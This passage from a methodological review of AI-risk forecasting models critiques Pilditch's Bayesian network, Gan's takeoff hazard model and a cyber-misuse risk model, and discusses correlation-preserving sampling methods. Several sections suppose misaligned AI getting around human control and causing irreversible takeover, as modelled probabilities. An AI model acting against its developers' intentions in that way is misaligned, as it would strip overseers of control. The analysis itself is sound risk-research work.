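Toby Pilditch's entry in the same contest, *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (2022), argues that multiplying a chain of probabilities hides common causes and unstated assumptions. He instead uses a Bayesian network with eleven true-or-false nodes. The central nodes cover what an AGI would need to cause a catastrophe: the means (enough power), a motive (misaligned goals) and an opportunity (a way around human control). Somebody also has to build it. If all four conditions hold, the probability of catastrophe in his network is 95% when people have an incentive to deploy the AGI and 10% when they don't.

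The probabilities of the five input nodes change from year to year. For each year, the program draws 10,000 sets of parameters from distributions around that year's central values. It calculates the whole network for each set and records the average and spread of the results.

Two inputs represent the timeline. One is whether enough affordable computing power and other resources exist to build AGI, and the other is whether anyone has a workable design. The probability of each rises linearly to 65% in 2070, with a standard deviation of 14.16 percentage points in that year. The other three inputs also rise over time. By 2070 there is a 50% chance that the people deploying an AGI can't understand its capabilities, a 40% chance that they don't understand the system they are putting it into, and a 20% chance that this system would give it the means to cause a catastrophe.

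| Pilditch's results, ± one standard deviation | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI built | 5.61% ± 2.65 | 31.55% ± 10.02 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| Catastrophe | – | 1.68% ± 1.25 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| Catastrophe, assuming AGI has been built | – | 5.32% ± 3.42 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

In the last row, AGI is more dangerous the later it arrives. Carlsmith's remark about 50 years of progress suggests the opposite. The two differ because Pilditch's network includes three trends that increase the danger but no node for progress in alignment research. He argues that better tools for inspecting AI could offset some of the growing complexity, but he assumes the complexity will outweigh them. Entering a shorter timeline into this network would therefore yield AGI that is safer on average.

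Pilditch chose straight lines to avoid extra assumptions, such as the year in which an S-shaped curve turns. But using a straight line also assumes that AGI is as likely to become feasible in 2069 as in 2030. A line from zero in 2022 to 65% in 2070 would pass 19% in 2036 and 38% in 2050, whereas Cotra's best guesses for transformative AI by those years were 18% and about 50%. Continued at the same slope, the line would pass 100% in 2096, so its slope has to change before the last year he reports.

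### One forecast, counted twice

The feasibility node and the design node have no arrow between them and no common parent. In a Bayesian network, this makes them independent, so the probability that both are true in 2070 is 65% × 65%, or 42%.

To check this against the published results, we worked through Pilditch's probability tables with the central values for 2070. In the results, people have an incentive to build and deploy AGI in 58% of the cases where a design exists. If the resources are also available, somebody builds it 76% of the time. The table compares two assumptions about the inputs.

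| How feasibility and design are related | Both true by 2070 | AGI built by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 42% | 32% | 1.6% |
| Always true or false together | 65% | 50% | 2.4% |

Pilditch's figures of 31.55% and 1.68% closely match the first row. The small differences probably come from drawing parameters at random, since the network includes a probability of 1% with a standard deviation of 5 points, which can't vary symmetrically.

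Treating feasibility and design as independent is hard to defend, given the sources of their numbers. Pilditch attributes the 65% for feasibility to analyses such as Cotra's, and the design node follows Carlsmith. But Carlsmith's 65% was already the probability that people could build and afford systems with the relevant abilities, which takes both a design and the resources. Cotra's forecast also covers both, since it includes better algorithms and cheaper chips. Progress on design is therefore part of what makes AGI feasible.

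A modeller can reasonably use separate nodes, because the world might have plenty of chips and no idea how to use them. The probabilities of the two nodes then have to multiply to about the original 65%. For instance, feasibility could have a probability of 75%, and design a probability of 87% given feasibility. Assigning 65% to each and multiplying counts the same doubt twice.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) considers models in which a catastrophe has to get past several layers of protection. Grossi argues that someone with no particular view about any layer should give catastrophe a higher probability than the simple calculation suggests, because of how the layers are related.

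The double counting also in effect delays AGI, although the error looks like a missing correlation between two nodes. On the straight line from 2022, each condition has a probability of about 28% in 2043. Multiplying them gives 8%, and allowing for incentives brings this down to about 6%, close to Pilditch's 5.61%. The second factor therefore removes about a third of the probability in 2070 but nearly three-quarters of it in 2043. In Pilditch's results, AGI arrives by 2043 in only 18% of the futures where somebody builds it by 2070, compared with 44% on a single straight line.

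However, it does not affect the risk assuming that AGI has been built. Both assumptions in the table give about 4.9% for that risk, because the probability that both conditions hold appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Someone who wants to use a number from Pilditch's network could combine his 5.32% with a better timeline and avoid this particular problem.

Correlating the random draws would not have been enough to fix the problem. If the program had used the same draw for both nodes in each run, so that a run with 80% for feasibility also had 80% for design, the average probability that both are true would have risen only from 42% to about 44%. The draws represent doubt about the two probabilities, so within a run the nodes would still behave like two separate tosses of a coin with the same bias, even though a workable design and the means to build it are closely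 connected.

### Why a spread around a probability doesn't restore the dates

Pilditch's timeline input is 65% give or take 14 points, which seems to contain more of the source model's uncertainty than Carlsmith's 65% with no spread. But the spread only describes uncertainty about the height of the cumulative curve in 2070, not how the curve rises to that height over the preceding years.

Suppose two forecasters are both sure that the probability of AGI by 2070 is exactly 65%, but one thinks that if AGI arrives by then, it will arrive in the 2030s, and the other thinks it will arrive in the 2060s. A third forecaster is torn between 50% and 80%, which average to 65%, and has no opinion about the decade. The Analytica model would treat the first two as identical, even though they disagree by about 30 years, and would give only the third a spread of probabilities.

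Drawing the probability at random doesn't restore the missing arrival year. One run of the Analytica model might draw 50% for the timeline premise and another might draw 80%, but neither specifies when AI arrives. If safety research is more likely to be ready in 2060 than in 2035, no run can represent that, however wide the distribution of probabilities.

Pilditch's yearly loop looks more promising because it gives a probability for every year, but it calculates each year separately. The run for 2070 doesn't distinguish AGI built in 2040 from AGI built in 2069, and it assesses both under the conditions of 2070. Pilditch acknowledges that he sets aside effects that carry over from one year to the next, and he notes a possible "sequencing issue" in his estimate for worlds where AGI has been built.

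His own results show the effect. Between 2070 and 2100, the probability that AGI has been built rises by 26.6 percentage points and the probability of catastrophe by 4.85. If newly built AGI accounted for all of the added catastrophe risk, it would need about an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe. But in the network, that chance is only 11%, even under the conditions of 2100. The rest of the increase arises because the program recalculates the risk from AGI that already existed in 2070, using the worse conditions of 2100.

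That might be the right treatment, because an old AGI could become dangerous long after its arrival if the world's infrastructure becomes more vulnerable. If instead the danger is settled when AGI first arrives, the yearly calculation overstates the risk. With all five lines starting from zero in 2022, and each AGI assessed under the conditions of the year it was built, the central values in Pilditch's tables give a risk of about 0.8% by 2070 instead of 1.6%. Nothing in the network shows which of the two readings a user has chosen.

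A simulation that kept the dates would begin each run by drawing a whole cumulative curve, then draw an arrival date from that curve and set the other inputs to suit the date. Second-order uncertainty would fit naturally as uncertainty about which curve is right. Pilditch suggests a similar approach for future work, in which the model splits into separate worlds once an event has happened.

### What a true-or-false node can hold

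All the nodes in Pilditch's network are true or false. AMTAIR, a system from Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis that uses language models to extract networks from written arguments, also has only true-or-false nodes. Several such nodes together can represent a timeline as a coarse distribution rather than a single probability.

Cotra's best guess, for example, needs three nodes:

- Transformative AI arrives by 2036 (18%).
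- It arrives by 2050. This is certain if the first node is true, and has a probability of 39% otherwise.
- It arrives by 2070. This is certain if the second node is true, and has a probability of 30% otherwise.

Together these give 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2070. A node for the readiness of safety research could then have arrows from all three nodes and a different probability for each period. The model still leaves out the exact year within a period. This matters little if the risk changes slowly, and a modeller could add more nodes where it changes fast.

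An extracted network can contain only what is in the text. Carlsmith's report gives one probability for one year for his first premise, so even a perfectly accurate extraction would produce a single node with a value of 65%. The other forecasts he cites would not help to fill in the curve, because they concern different kinds of AI and come from different groups of people. An extraction system that treated them all as forecasts of the same event would find a probability of 54% by 2040 and perhaps 30% by 2066, but a cumulative probability cannot fall over time.

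A high score for extraction accuracy would show that the network matches Carlsmith's report, but it would not measure how much of the original forecast the report kept. Restoring the dates requires going back to a source that has them, such as Cotra's spreadsheet, and then re-estimating the other five premises for each period.

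## How do models of risk over time use takeoff forecasts and capability measures?

Carlsmith's premises concern whether a catastrophe happens by 2070, not how long the danger lasts. Other models assign a hazard, the probability of catastrophe per month or year given that none has happened yet, and add it up over a period. The total risk then depends on the length of that period, which a timeline or takeoff forecast can supply.

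### The risks of waiting

McAleese estimates that each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by about one percentage point. To weigh this against the dangers of waiting, he uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Step risk comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and doesn't grow while we wait for it. An aligned superintelligence could end most state risks, so each year without one adds state risk that it might have prevented.

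McAleese takes his estimates of these risks from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Over a century, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Natural pandemics have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and so do all other natural dangers combined. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year, or about 1/300 of the gain from a year of alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years.

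The risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delaying superintelligence. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers combine to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, humanity might face only the risk from AI, rather than having to survive the other technologies without its help and then face AI as well.

How much this matters depends on when those technologies arrive. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk is less than 0.1 points a year, compared with the reduction of about one point in AI risk that McAleese expects from a year's delay. But if nearly all of the 8% fell within two years in the 2040s, delaying superintelligence from just before those years to just after them would add as much as eight points of risk, while reducing AI risk by about two. The calculation therefore needs a timeline for AI and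 another for the technologies AI might protect us from. McAleese lists several forecasts of when AI will arrive, but his estimate uses only the effect of one year's delay.

He also treats superintelligence as a single event, so his risk depends on the date of arrival but not on the length of takeoff.

### Hazard along a takeoff

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models the takeoff itself. The model follows one AI company as its AI's capability, F, rises from 0 (the Automated Coder milestone) to 1 (outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). The company initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and more capable AI speeds up research.

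The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The state part, h(F), is the monthly risk of operating AI at capability level F, since AI in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. The step part, k(F), is the risk for each unit of capability gained, because training a stronger model is dangerous however slowly the company does it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both parts in the same proportion. Adding log 2 to S halves all later hazard.

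The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the takeoff. If H is ln 4, or about 1.39, the probability is 75%. Halving H reduces the probability by only a third, to 50%.

Slower capability research exposes the world to each level of AI for longer, which raises total state risk but does not by itself change total step risk. It also gives safety researchers more time to learn before each level arrives, which reduces both kinds of risk. In Gan's baseline, the learning outweighs the longer exposure, because eight months of safety research at the initial 5% share halves all later hazard. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, taking computing power from capability research would reduce risk less than taking it from customers, because of the longer exposure.

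Gan's model starts at Automated Coder with no safety knowledge, whatever the year. A company that reaches this milestone in 2035, after years of extra alignment research, starts with no more safety knowledge than one that reaches it in 2027. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of later arrival that McAleese estimates. A modeller could add it by starting S at a higher value for later arrivals. If early arrival also tends to bring a short takeoff, the most dangerous futures would then be those that start with little safety knowledge and have little time to gain more.

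### The worked example behind the numbers

Gan takes the length and danger of the takeoff from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The post describes several ways for the US government to slow AI development, including a monthly limit on the risk each company may take. In the example, which illustrates this limit, hypothetical assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. They think regulation based on their risk assessments could lower that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three leading companies over the takeoff, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month.

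The team gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Even the monthly limit depends on the assumed length of the takeoff. If three companies each take a 1% risk every month, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. Over a three-year takeoff, the same monthly risk would total 66%.

Gan uses the 18 months and the 75% directly, but has to interpret the 40%. In his model, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues, lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. He uses this drop to calculate how productive safety research must be. But the AI Futures Project attributed the 40% to regulation that responds to risk throughout the takeoff. It also argued that extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when smarter AI can help with alignment. Crediting the whole reduction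 to an early pause therefore probably makes early safety research look more productive than the example implies. Gan acknowledges that the pause is his own modelling choice, and tries 30% and 50% in place of 40%.

He treats the 75% as the top of a range and repeats the analysis with 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's probability of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Under the main policy he studies, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff. The company starts by spending more than a third of its computing power on safety, then gradually returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Early safety spending helps because the knowledge gained protects against nearly all of the later hazard.

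### When the length of takeoff matters

Gan mainly asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from research delays the finished AI, which is a large loss if customers would receive much more computing power once that research ends. His funding threshold, 63.5% in the baseline, is the share of computing power going to customers after takeoff at which taking from either source would be equally harmful. If customers could use everything that capability research frees up, they would get 95%, and the extra computing power for safety should come from them. If they could use only their original 45%, some should come from capability research too.

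The table shows how the threshold and the risk at full speed change with the length of takeoff.

| Length of takeoff | Funding threshold | Full-speed risk, as Gan sets it | Full-speed risk with the 18-month hazard functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 60.6% | 75% | 89% |
| 18 months | 63.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 36 months | 60.9% | 75% | 35% |

Whenever Gan changes the takeoff length, he adjusts the hazard functions so that a takeoff at full speed still has a 75% risk. This is reasonable if the 75% is a judgement about takeoff in general, but it means that takeoff length cannot affect the full-speed risk. A modeller who drew 1,000 lengths and made the same adjustment each time would get a full-speed risk of 75% in every run, and might wrongly conclude that length was unimportant.

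We calculated the last column by running Gan's equations with the same hazard functions and safety productivity as in the 18-month case. In a 36-month takeoff, the longer exposure alone would raise the risk from 75% to about 82%, but the additional safety knowledge brings it down to 35%. If the three lengths were equally likely, the average risk would be 66%, nine points below the result for the middle length. These figures depend heavily on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes. If it were much less productive, a longer takeoff could raise the risk.

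Even with Gan's adjustment, the length of the takeoff affects the risk once a policy is in place. The front-loaded safety plan lowers the risk to 51% in an 18-month takeoff and to 25% in a 36-month one, where researchers have twice as long to learn.

The funding threshold, by contrast, barely changes with takeoff length. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the finished AI by 0.07 months in a 9-month takeoff and 0.15 months in a 36-month one. But in a longer takeoff, customers who fund safety also give up services for longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. The threshold is well above 45% and well below 95% for all three lengths, so the answer to who should fund safety stays the same. Assuming a single takeoff length is therefore fairly harmless for that question, but not for estimating the risk.

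This stability comes partly from Gan setting the budget as a percentage, 11.5% of the services customers would receive during takeoff. The amount they may lose therefore rises with the length of takeoff, and the 36-month budget is 3.7 times the 18-month one. If Gan had fixed the amount instead, a longer takeoff would have left a smaller percentage for safety, and the threshold would probably have moved more. The threshold rises from 63.5% to 106.5% when the budget triples to 34.5%, and a threshold above 100% means that taking from research sacrifices less than taking from customers, however much customers can use.

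### Trying other values is not the same as sampling

Gan varies most of his inputs one at a time, which is a good way to find out which of them could change a conclusion. The share of computing power that goes to capability research matters much more for the funding question than takeoff length does. If that share is above 64%, research should pay even if customers could use everything it frees up. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that at least 62% of its spending on computing power in 2025, and 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. A better estimate of how much of that spending was for capability research would do more to settle the funding question than a full distribution of takeoff lengths.

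Trying alternative values doesn't give an average, though, because the values have no probabilities. It can also miss the tails. Gan calls 36 months a slow case, but he reports that the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Each of those forecasts gives at least a 10% chance of a takeoff longer than 43 months, which is longer than any he tried.

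Gan's model could not simply be extended to 15.5 years, because computing power that doubled every six months for that long would grow two-billion-fold. A very slow takeoff would almost certainly involve slower growth in computing power, so a modeller would have to change both inputs together. Gan tests each separately and finds that neither moves the threshold much, but this doesn't show the effect of changing both. A modeller could get combinations of the two inputs, along with their probabilities, by sampling complete runs from a takeoff model, which already draws its own uncertain inputs.

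Gan does not assign probabilities to the uncertainties about safety research itself. He considers 13 possibilities, including unproductive research, knowledge that partly fails to carry over to stronger AI, and safety work that also speeds up capabilities. For each, he finds the best constant division of computing power. He then looks for the single division with the smallest worst-case shortfall from these best results. If customers can use all the computing power that research frees up, the worst shortfall is 5.9 percentage points of risk, which occurs when safety work also advances capabilities. In the ten possibilities without this side effect, the shortfall is close to zero.

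This is useful to a regulator who must choose a rule before knowing how safety research works. It doesn't give a single probability of catastrophe, because under the same rule the risk is 31% if safety research is especially productive and over 99% if most of the danger continues after takeoff.

### Using benchmark scores instead of dates

A risk model can also take AI capability itself as its input. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, the model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

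The team first estimates these quantities for attackers with no useful help from AI. It then asks how the quantities would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular problems from two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 hacking-competition tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities that companies paid people to find. The team uses the hardest task the AI can complete as the input, rather than the percentage of tasks it solves.

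For ransomware attacks on small firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI at each of five levels would affect the model's quantities. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. Because this one kind of attack required about 50 estimates from each expert, the team covered the other eight by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. Claude's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. For ransomware, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than Claude's, so the results for the other eight attacks may be too low.

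An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded and given the AI's benchmark level, then multiply:

P(success) = Π P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ is success at step i, and B is the benchmark level. Conditioning only on the previous step works if reaching that step means all earlier steps succeeded too. The benchmark level also links the steps, since better AI can make several of them easier at once.

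In the reactor example, treating the two valves as independent understated the chance that both fail. Averaging each step's probability of success over the possible levels of AI before multiplying would similarly understate the chance of a successful attack. The network avoids this error because, within each run, all steps that rely on the same benchmark use the same level.

The simulation also preserves disagreement between experts. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that expert's distributions. Bates's simulation instead picked a new respondent for each step, which broke the link between a person's answers. If some experts think AI helps attackers at every step and others think it hardly helps at all, Murray and colleagues' method keeps both views. But it describes no link between the draws for one expert, so an expert who thinks either all their estimates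 are too low or none are cannot express this by giving a separate range for each.

Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI capability. The first represents the best systems of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and the second represents AI that can solve every task. For seven of the nine attacks, the expected loss is higher at the first level than without AI, and considerably higher still at the second. The team doesn't give a date or a probability for either level. They call the results illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

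A forecast would nevertheless fit easily, because the network accepts a distribution over benchmark levels as well as a single level. The expected loss is then an average over those levels, just as the overall risk was an average over arrival dates. If AI in some year had a 40% chance of solving every task and a 60% chance of remaining at the 2025 level, the model would weight the losses for those two outcomes by 40% and 60%. The forecast would have to cover both benchmarks jointly, because AI that improves greatly on Cybench will probably improve on BountyBench too. Drawing the two levels independently would produce too many futures in which AI masters one benchmark and makes no progress on the other.

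Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave a lot of uncertainty about the harm. The experts disagreed more about the number of attacks and the damage as the benchmark tasks got harder, perhaps because nobody has yet seen what criminals do with AI that can do the harder tasks. The benchmarks also don't measure some relevant abilities, such as deceiving people.

Attackers may get a capability well after its developer does, or never. An earlier version of the approach, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), allowed for this by splitting one step into the chance that attackers have access to the capability and the chance that they succeed if they have it. The nine later models assume attackers have full access. Anyone who adds a timeline to them should therefore forecast when attackers will be able to use AI at each level.

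## How can the source model's correlations be kept?

The simplest way to keep a source model's correlations is to pass on its sample runs whole, so that the date, takeoff length and computing power from each run stay together. This requires access to the runs. A modeller who can see only the published percentiles, or whose network accepts only a few discrete values, needs another method and usually loses some information.

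### Passing the runs as rows

Suppose a source model produces 1,000 runs that match the version of the three-date example in which early arrivals mostly come with fast takeoffs. The table shows the effect of shuffling the takeoff column without changing the dates.

| Arrival | Runs | Fast takeoffs, rows intact | Fast takeoffs, column shuffled | Risk, rows intact | Risk, column shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
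| 2029 | 300 | 240 | about 150 | 68% | about 50% |
| 2034 | 400 | 200 | about 200 | 25% | about 25% |
| 2050 | 300 | 60 | about 150 | 6% | about 7.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 32.2% | about 27.3% |

With the rows intact, the risk network looks up the risk for each row's date and takeoff speed, then averages the results to get 32.2%. Shuffling the columns independently gives a result within about half a point of 27.3%, the figure for independent inputs. Sorting each column separately, an easy mistake in a spreadsheet, would pair the earliest dates with the fastest takeoffs and give 35.5%. Checking each column on its own would not reveal either error.

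The number of rows also matters. If a source model draws its runs at random, the average risk from 1,000 rows has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With only 40 rows, the number of trajectories METR plotted, the standard error would be 4.7 points, about as much as the correlation adds. A modeller using METR's forecast should therefore run its public notebook many more times instead of reading values off the chart.

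ProbabilityManagement.org, a nonprofit, maintains a file format for such libraries. Its *SIP Standard Specification* (2016) defines a Stochastic Information Packet (SIP) as a list of N possible values of one uncertain quantity, each with probability 1/N. A set of SIPs whose rows belong together is a Stochastic Library Unit with Relationships Preserved (SLURP). Every SLURP has a true-or-false label for whether its columns are "coherent", meaning their rows still match. Anyone who reorders one column has to reorder the others in the same way. Row-by-row arithmetic on coherent columns produces a new column that also matches, so a risk modeller could add the calculated risk to the library and pass it on to a third model.

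The format grew out of work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which simulated many exploration projects separately but needed to add up the results. *Towards a Simulation Network or the Medium Is the Monte Carlo* (Savage and Thibault, 2015) explains that the projects all used the same list of oil prices. If oil cost $60 a barrel on trial 437 for one project, it cost $60 on trial 437 for every other. *The ChanceOmeter* (INFORMS, 2026) reports that the library of results held 1,000 trials of 20 measures over 25 years for 100 projects, or 50 million numbers. The simulations took hours, but managers could then compare thousands of portfolios by addition. Teams that model safety research and AI regulation separately could combine their results in the same way if they used the same list of arrival dates.

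Stored samples have practical drawbacks. *The Copula Layer of the 3.0 Standard* notes that the files can grow very large and that users can't change the number of trials. The 2016 format also requires all rows to be equally likely, so a future with a 1% probability gets about ten rows in 1,000. A run in which AI never arrives needs a special code in the date column. If such runs made up a fifth of the library and carried no risk, deleting them would raise the estimated risk by a quarter.

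Compression can also distort values. The functions in Analytica's *Stochastic Information Packets (SIPs)* round each value to one of 256 or 65,536 levels. If dates are spread over a century, 256 evenly spaced levels are less than five months apart. But if training requirements run from 10^24 to 10^40 operations, even 65,536 evenly spaced levels would lump together nearly everything below 10^35. Storing the logarithm solves this.

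A library also can't show the effect of a policy that changes the source model's inputs. If a government taxes chips, the rows still contain the results without the tax. Savage and Thibault describe a defence contractor that dealt with a similar problem by saving a separate library for each combination of engineering options in a communication system. Forecasters could likewise publish one library for each policy they expect people to ask about.

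### Passing distributions and a measure of dependence

If the runs aren't available, a modeller can combine the published distribution for each quantity with an estimate of how the quantities vary together. This can be done with a copula, a mathematical function that links several distributions without changing their individual shapes. The later version of the nonprofit's standard stores formulas and a copula instead of samples, which can shrink the files by several orders of magnitude and lets users generate as many trials as they like.

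The most common choice is the Gaussian, or normal, copula. SAS's *COPULA Procedure* takes a correlation matrix as the input for this copula. The program draws normally distributed numbers with the chosen correlations, converts each number to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of that variable's distribution. If one draw gives the 10th percentile for the arrival date and the 20th for takeoff length, that run has an early arrival and a fairly short takeoff.

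In the three-date example, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.62 between date and takeoff length reproduces the 80%, 50% and 20% chances of a fast takeoff, and therefore the 32.2% risk. It fits well because those chances fall evenly from one date to the next. Suppose the chances were 90%, 20% and 50%. A Gaussian copula that matched their rank correlation (the correlation between the two quantities' positions when sorted) would give 70%, 50% and 30% instead. The overall risk would barely change, from 30.9% to 30.6%, but 2034 would appear to contribute 10 percentage points of it instead of 6.4.

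Other copulas concentrate the dependence in different parts of the range. According to SigmaZone's software documentation, the Clayton copula ties low values together more strongly than high ones, and the Gumbel copula does the reverse. Early dates and short takeoffs are both low values, so the choice of copula affects how often the model produces the most dangerous futures, which combine the two. The table compares copulas with the same overall strength of dependence. If we pick two futures at random from any one of them, there is a 75% chance that the one with the earlier arrival also has the shorter takeoff.

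| Copula | Chance that takeoff is among the shortest 5%, if arrival is among the earliest 5% |
|---|---|
| Gumbel | 29% |
| Gaussian | 40% |
| Clayton | 71% |

If the inputs were independent, the chance would be 5%. A single published correlation therefore gives little information about how often the extremes coincide, and using a Gaussian copula by default means assuming how often they do.

The number of correlations also grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to 190 for twenty. They have to be consistent with each other, since two quantities that both closely follow a third can't move in opposite directions. A non-parametric Bayesian network, developed by Anca Hanea, Dorota Kurowicka and Roger Cooke among others, makes the correlations more manageable. Each node can have a distribution of any shape, and each arrow has a rank correlation instead of a large probability table. Pairs with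 no arrow between them don't need a separate number. *Pair-copula Bayesian networks* (2012) takes a related approach, building the joint distribution from copulas for two quantities at a time, so the shape of the dependence can differ between links.

### Cutting the dates into intervals

Many risk networks accept only discrete values. For these, the modeller divides the dates into intervals, calculates the share of source-model runs in each, and fills in the probability of every other node for each interval. The modeller can divide takeoff length and computing power in the same way.

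Coarse intervals don't change the overall risk if the modeller averages correctly within them. Suppose the network merges 2029 and 2034 into "by 2034". Most of the fast takeoffs in this period happen in 2029, so the risk given a fast takeoff should be close to the 2029 figure. Weighting the two years by how many runs with each takeoff speed fall in them gives a risk of 62% for a fast takeoff and 12% for a slow one, and the total is still 32.2%. If the modeller instead weights the years by their overall probabilities, the figures become 57% and 14%, and the total falls to 30.7%, because the network then keeps the correlation between year and takeoff speed across intervals but loses some of it within them.

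A merged interval also hides changes in the forecast within it, as Carlsmith's single probability for 2070 did. If new evidence moved 20 percentage points of probability from 2034 to 2029, the true risk would rise to 40.8%, but the network would still give 32.2%.

Narrower intervals reduce these errors. If the risk curve is smooth, dates are spread evenly within each interval, and the midpoint represents all of them, halving the width cuts the error by about three-quarters. But narrower intervals also make the probability table larger. With ten levels each for date, takeoff length and computing power, a node that depends on all three needs 1,000 rows of probabilities. That is too many for a panel of experts to fill in by hand, and 10,000 runs of the source model would supply an average of only ten per combination, with none for many combinations.

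### Running both models as one

A modeller can also put both sets of equations in one program, as MTAIR set out to do, and draw every uncertain parameter once per run. If the source model's code is public, the modeller doesn't have to rewrite it, because the risk program can call it at the start of each run and use any of its internal variables.

Only this method lets a policy change the source model's inputs and carries the effects through to the risk in the same run. A tax on chips would raise hardware prices, delay AI and reduce the number of developers, all by amounts that vary from run to run. But the combined model is slower, and somebody has to update the connection whenever the forecasters release a new version. It also can't supply correlations that the source model's equations leave out, as happens with Cotra's fixed hardware trends.

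### When the risk network learns something

Suppose 2030 ends and AI has not arrived. A modeller with a library of intact rows deletes the 300 rows with a 2029 arrival and averages the other 700. The risk falls from 32.2% to 16.9%, and the probability of a fast takeoff falls from 50% to 37% because most of the deleted rows had fast takeoffs. With a shuffled column, the probability of a fast takeoff would stay near 50%, and the risk would fall only to about 17.5%.

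Deleting rows also revises the source model's other parameters, if the library includes them. In the earlier hardware example, AI arrived early in 80% of futures with cheap hardware and 20% of those with expensive hardware. If AI doesn't arrive early, the probability that hardware is cheap drops from 50% to 20%, and the remaining risk is 12%. A modeller who ruled out early arrival but kept the probability of cheap hardware at 50% would get 15%.

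This kind of evidence should clearly revise the source model, because that model is about the timing of AI. Evidence about the risk network's own nodes is harder to handle. Suppose a panel guesses that emergency AI legislation has a 60% chance of passing this year if AI arrives early and a 20% chance if it arrives late, and the legislation then passes. Bayes' rule raises the probability of early arrival from an assumed 50% to 75%. In the hardware example, that raises the risk from 28% to 36%, ignoring any effect of the law itself. Should a guess about politics have so much influence on a forecast built from data about chips and algorithms?

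Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, examines models in which the answer is no. A cut works as a one-way valve between two parts of a model. Let φ be the source model's parameters and Z the evidence about AI progress. Let θ be the risk network's unknown quantities and Y the evidence about them. A full Bayesian calculation uses both kinds of evidence for φ:

p(θ, φ | Y, Z) = p(θ | Y, φ) × p(φ | Y, Z)

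The cut version uses only Z for φ:

p\*(θ, φ) = p(θ | Y, φ) × p(φ | Z)

In the example, the probability of early arrival would stay at 50% after the legislation passed. Plummer gives three reasons for making a cut: the formula linking the two parts is speculative, one source of data is more reliable than the other, or the full calculation is too difficult. The first two often apply to AI risk networks.

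A cut can change the answer greatly. Plummer's example relates the prevalence of human papillomavirus in 13 countries to rates of cervical cancer. In the full calculation, the cancer data altered the estimates of how common the virus was, even though surveys had measured this directly. As a result, the estimates of the link between infection and cancer barely overlapped with those from the cut model.

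Cuts also have to be computed carefully. The standard shortcut in OpenBUGS, a widely used statistics program, gave three different answers with three different sampling methods, and each run appeared to have settled on the right one. Plummer's more reliable alternative is to draw many values of φ from Z alone, fit the second model separately for each as if that value were known, and pool the results. A modeller who runs a risk network on each row of a sample library and sends no information back to the source model is doing the same thing, and so has made a cut, even if unintentionally.

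Markov melding gives the opposite answer, because evidence from each model revises the other. For a shared quantity φ, Goudie and colleagues use

p(φ, ψ₁, ψ₂ | y₁, y₂) ∝ p_pool(φ) × [p₁(φ, ψ₁, y₁) / p₁(φ)] × [p₂(φ, ψ₂, y₂) / p₂(φ)]

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the models' other parameters, and y₁ and y₂ are their data. Dividing by p₁(φ) and p₂(φ) removes the two models' priors for the shared quantity φ, and a single pooled prior replaces them.

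One of their examples is a study of lapwings. Recoveries of ringed birds suggested that frost reduced adult survival, but census data on population size indicated a weaker effect. A one-way calculation from the ringing data to the census model would have missed this correction. The team fitted the models in two stages, with the second accepting or rejecting samples from the first according to how well they fitted the census data. The first stage took seven hours and the second six and a half, compared with 22 hours for a standard calculation of the whole model.

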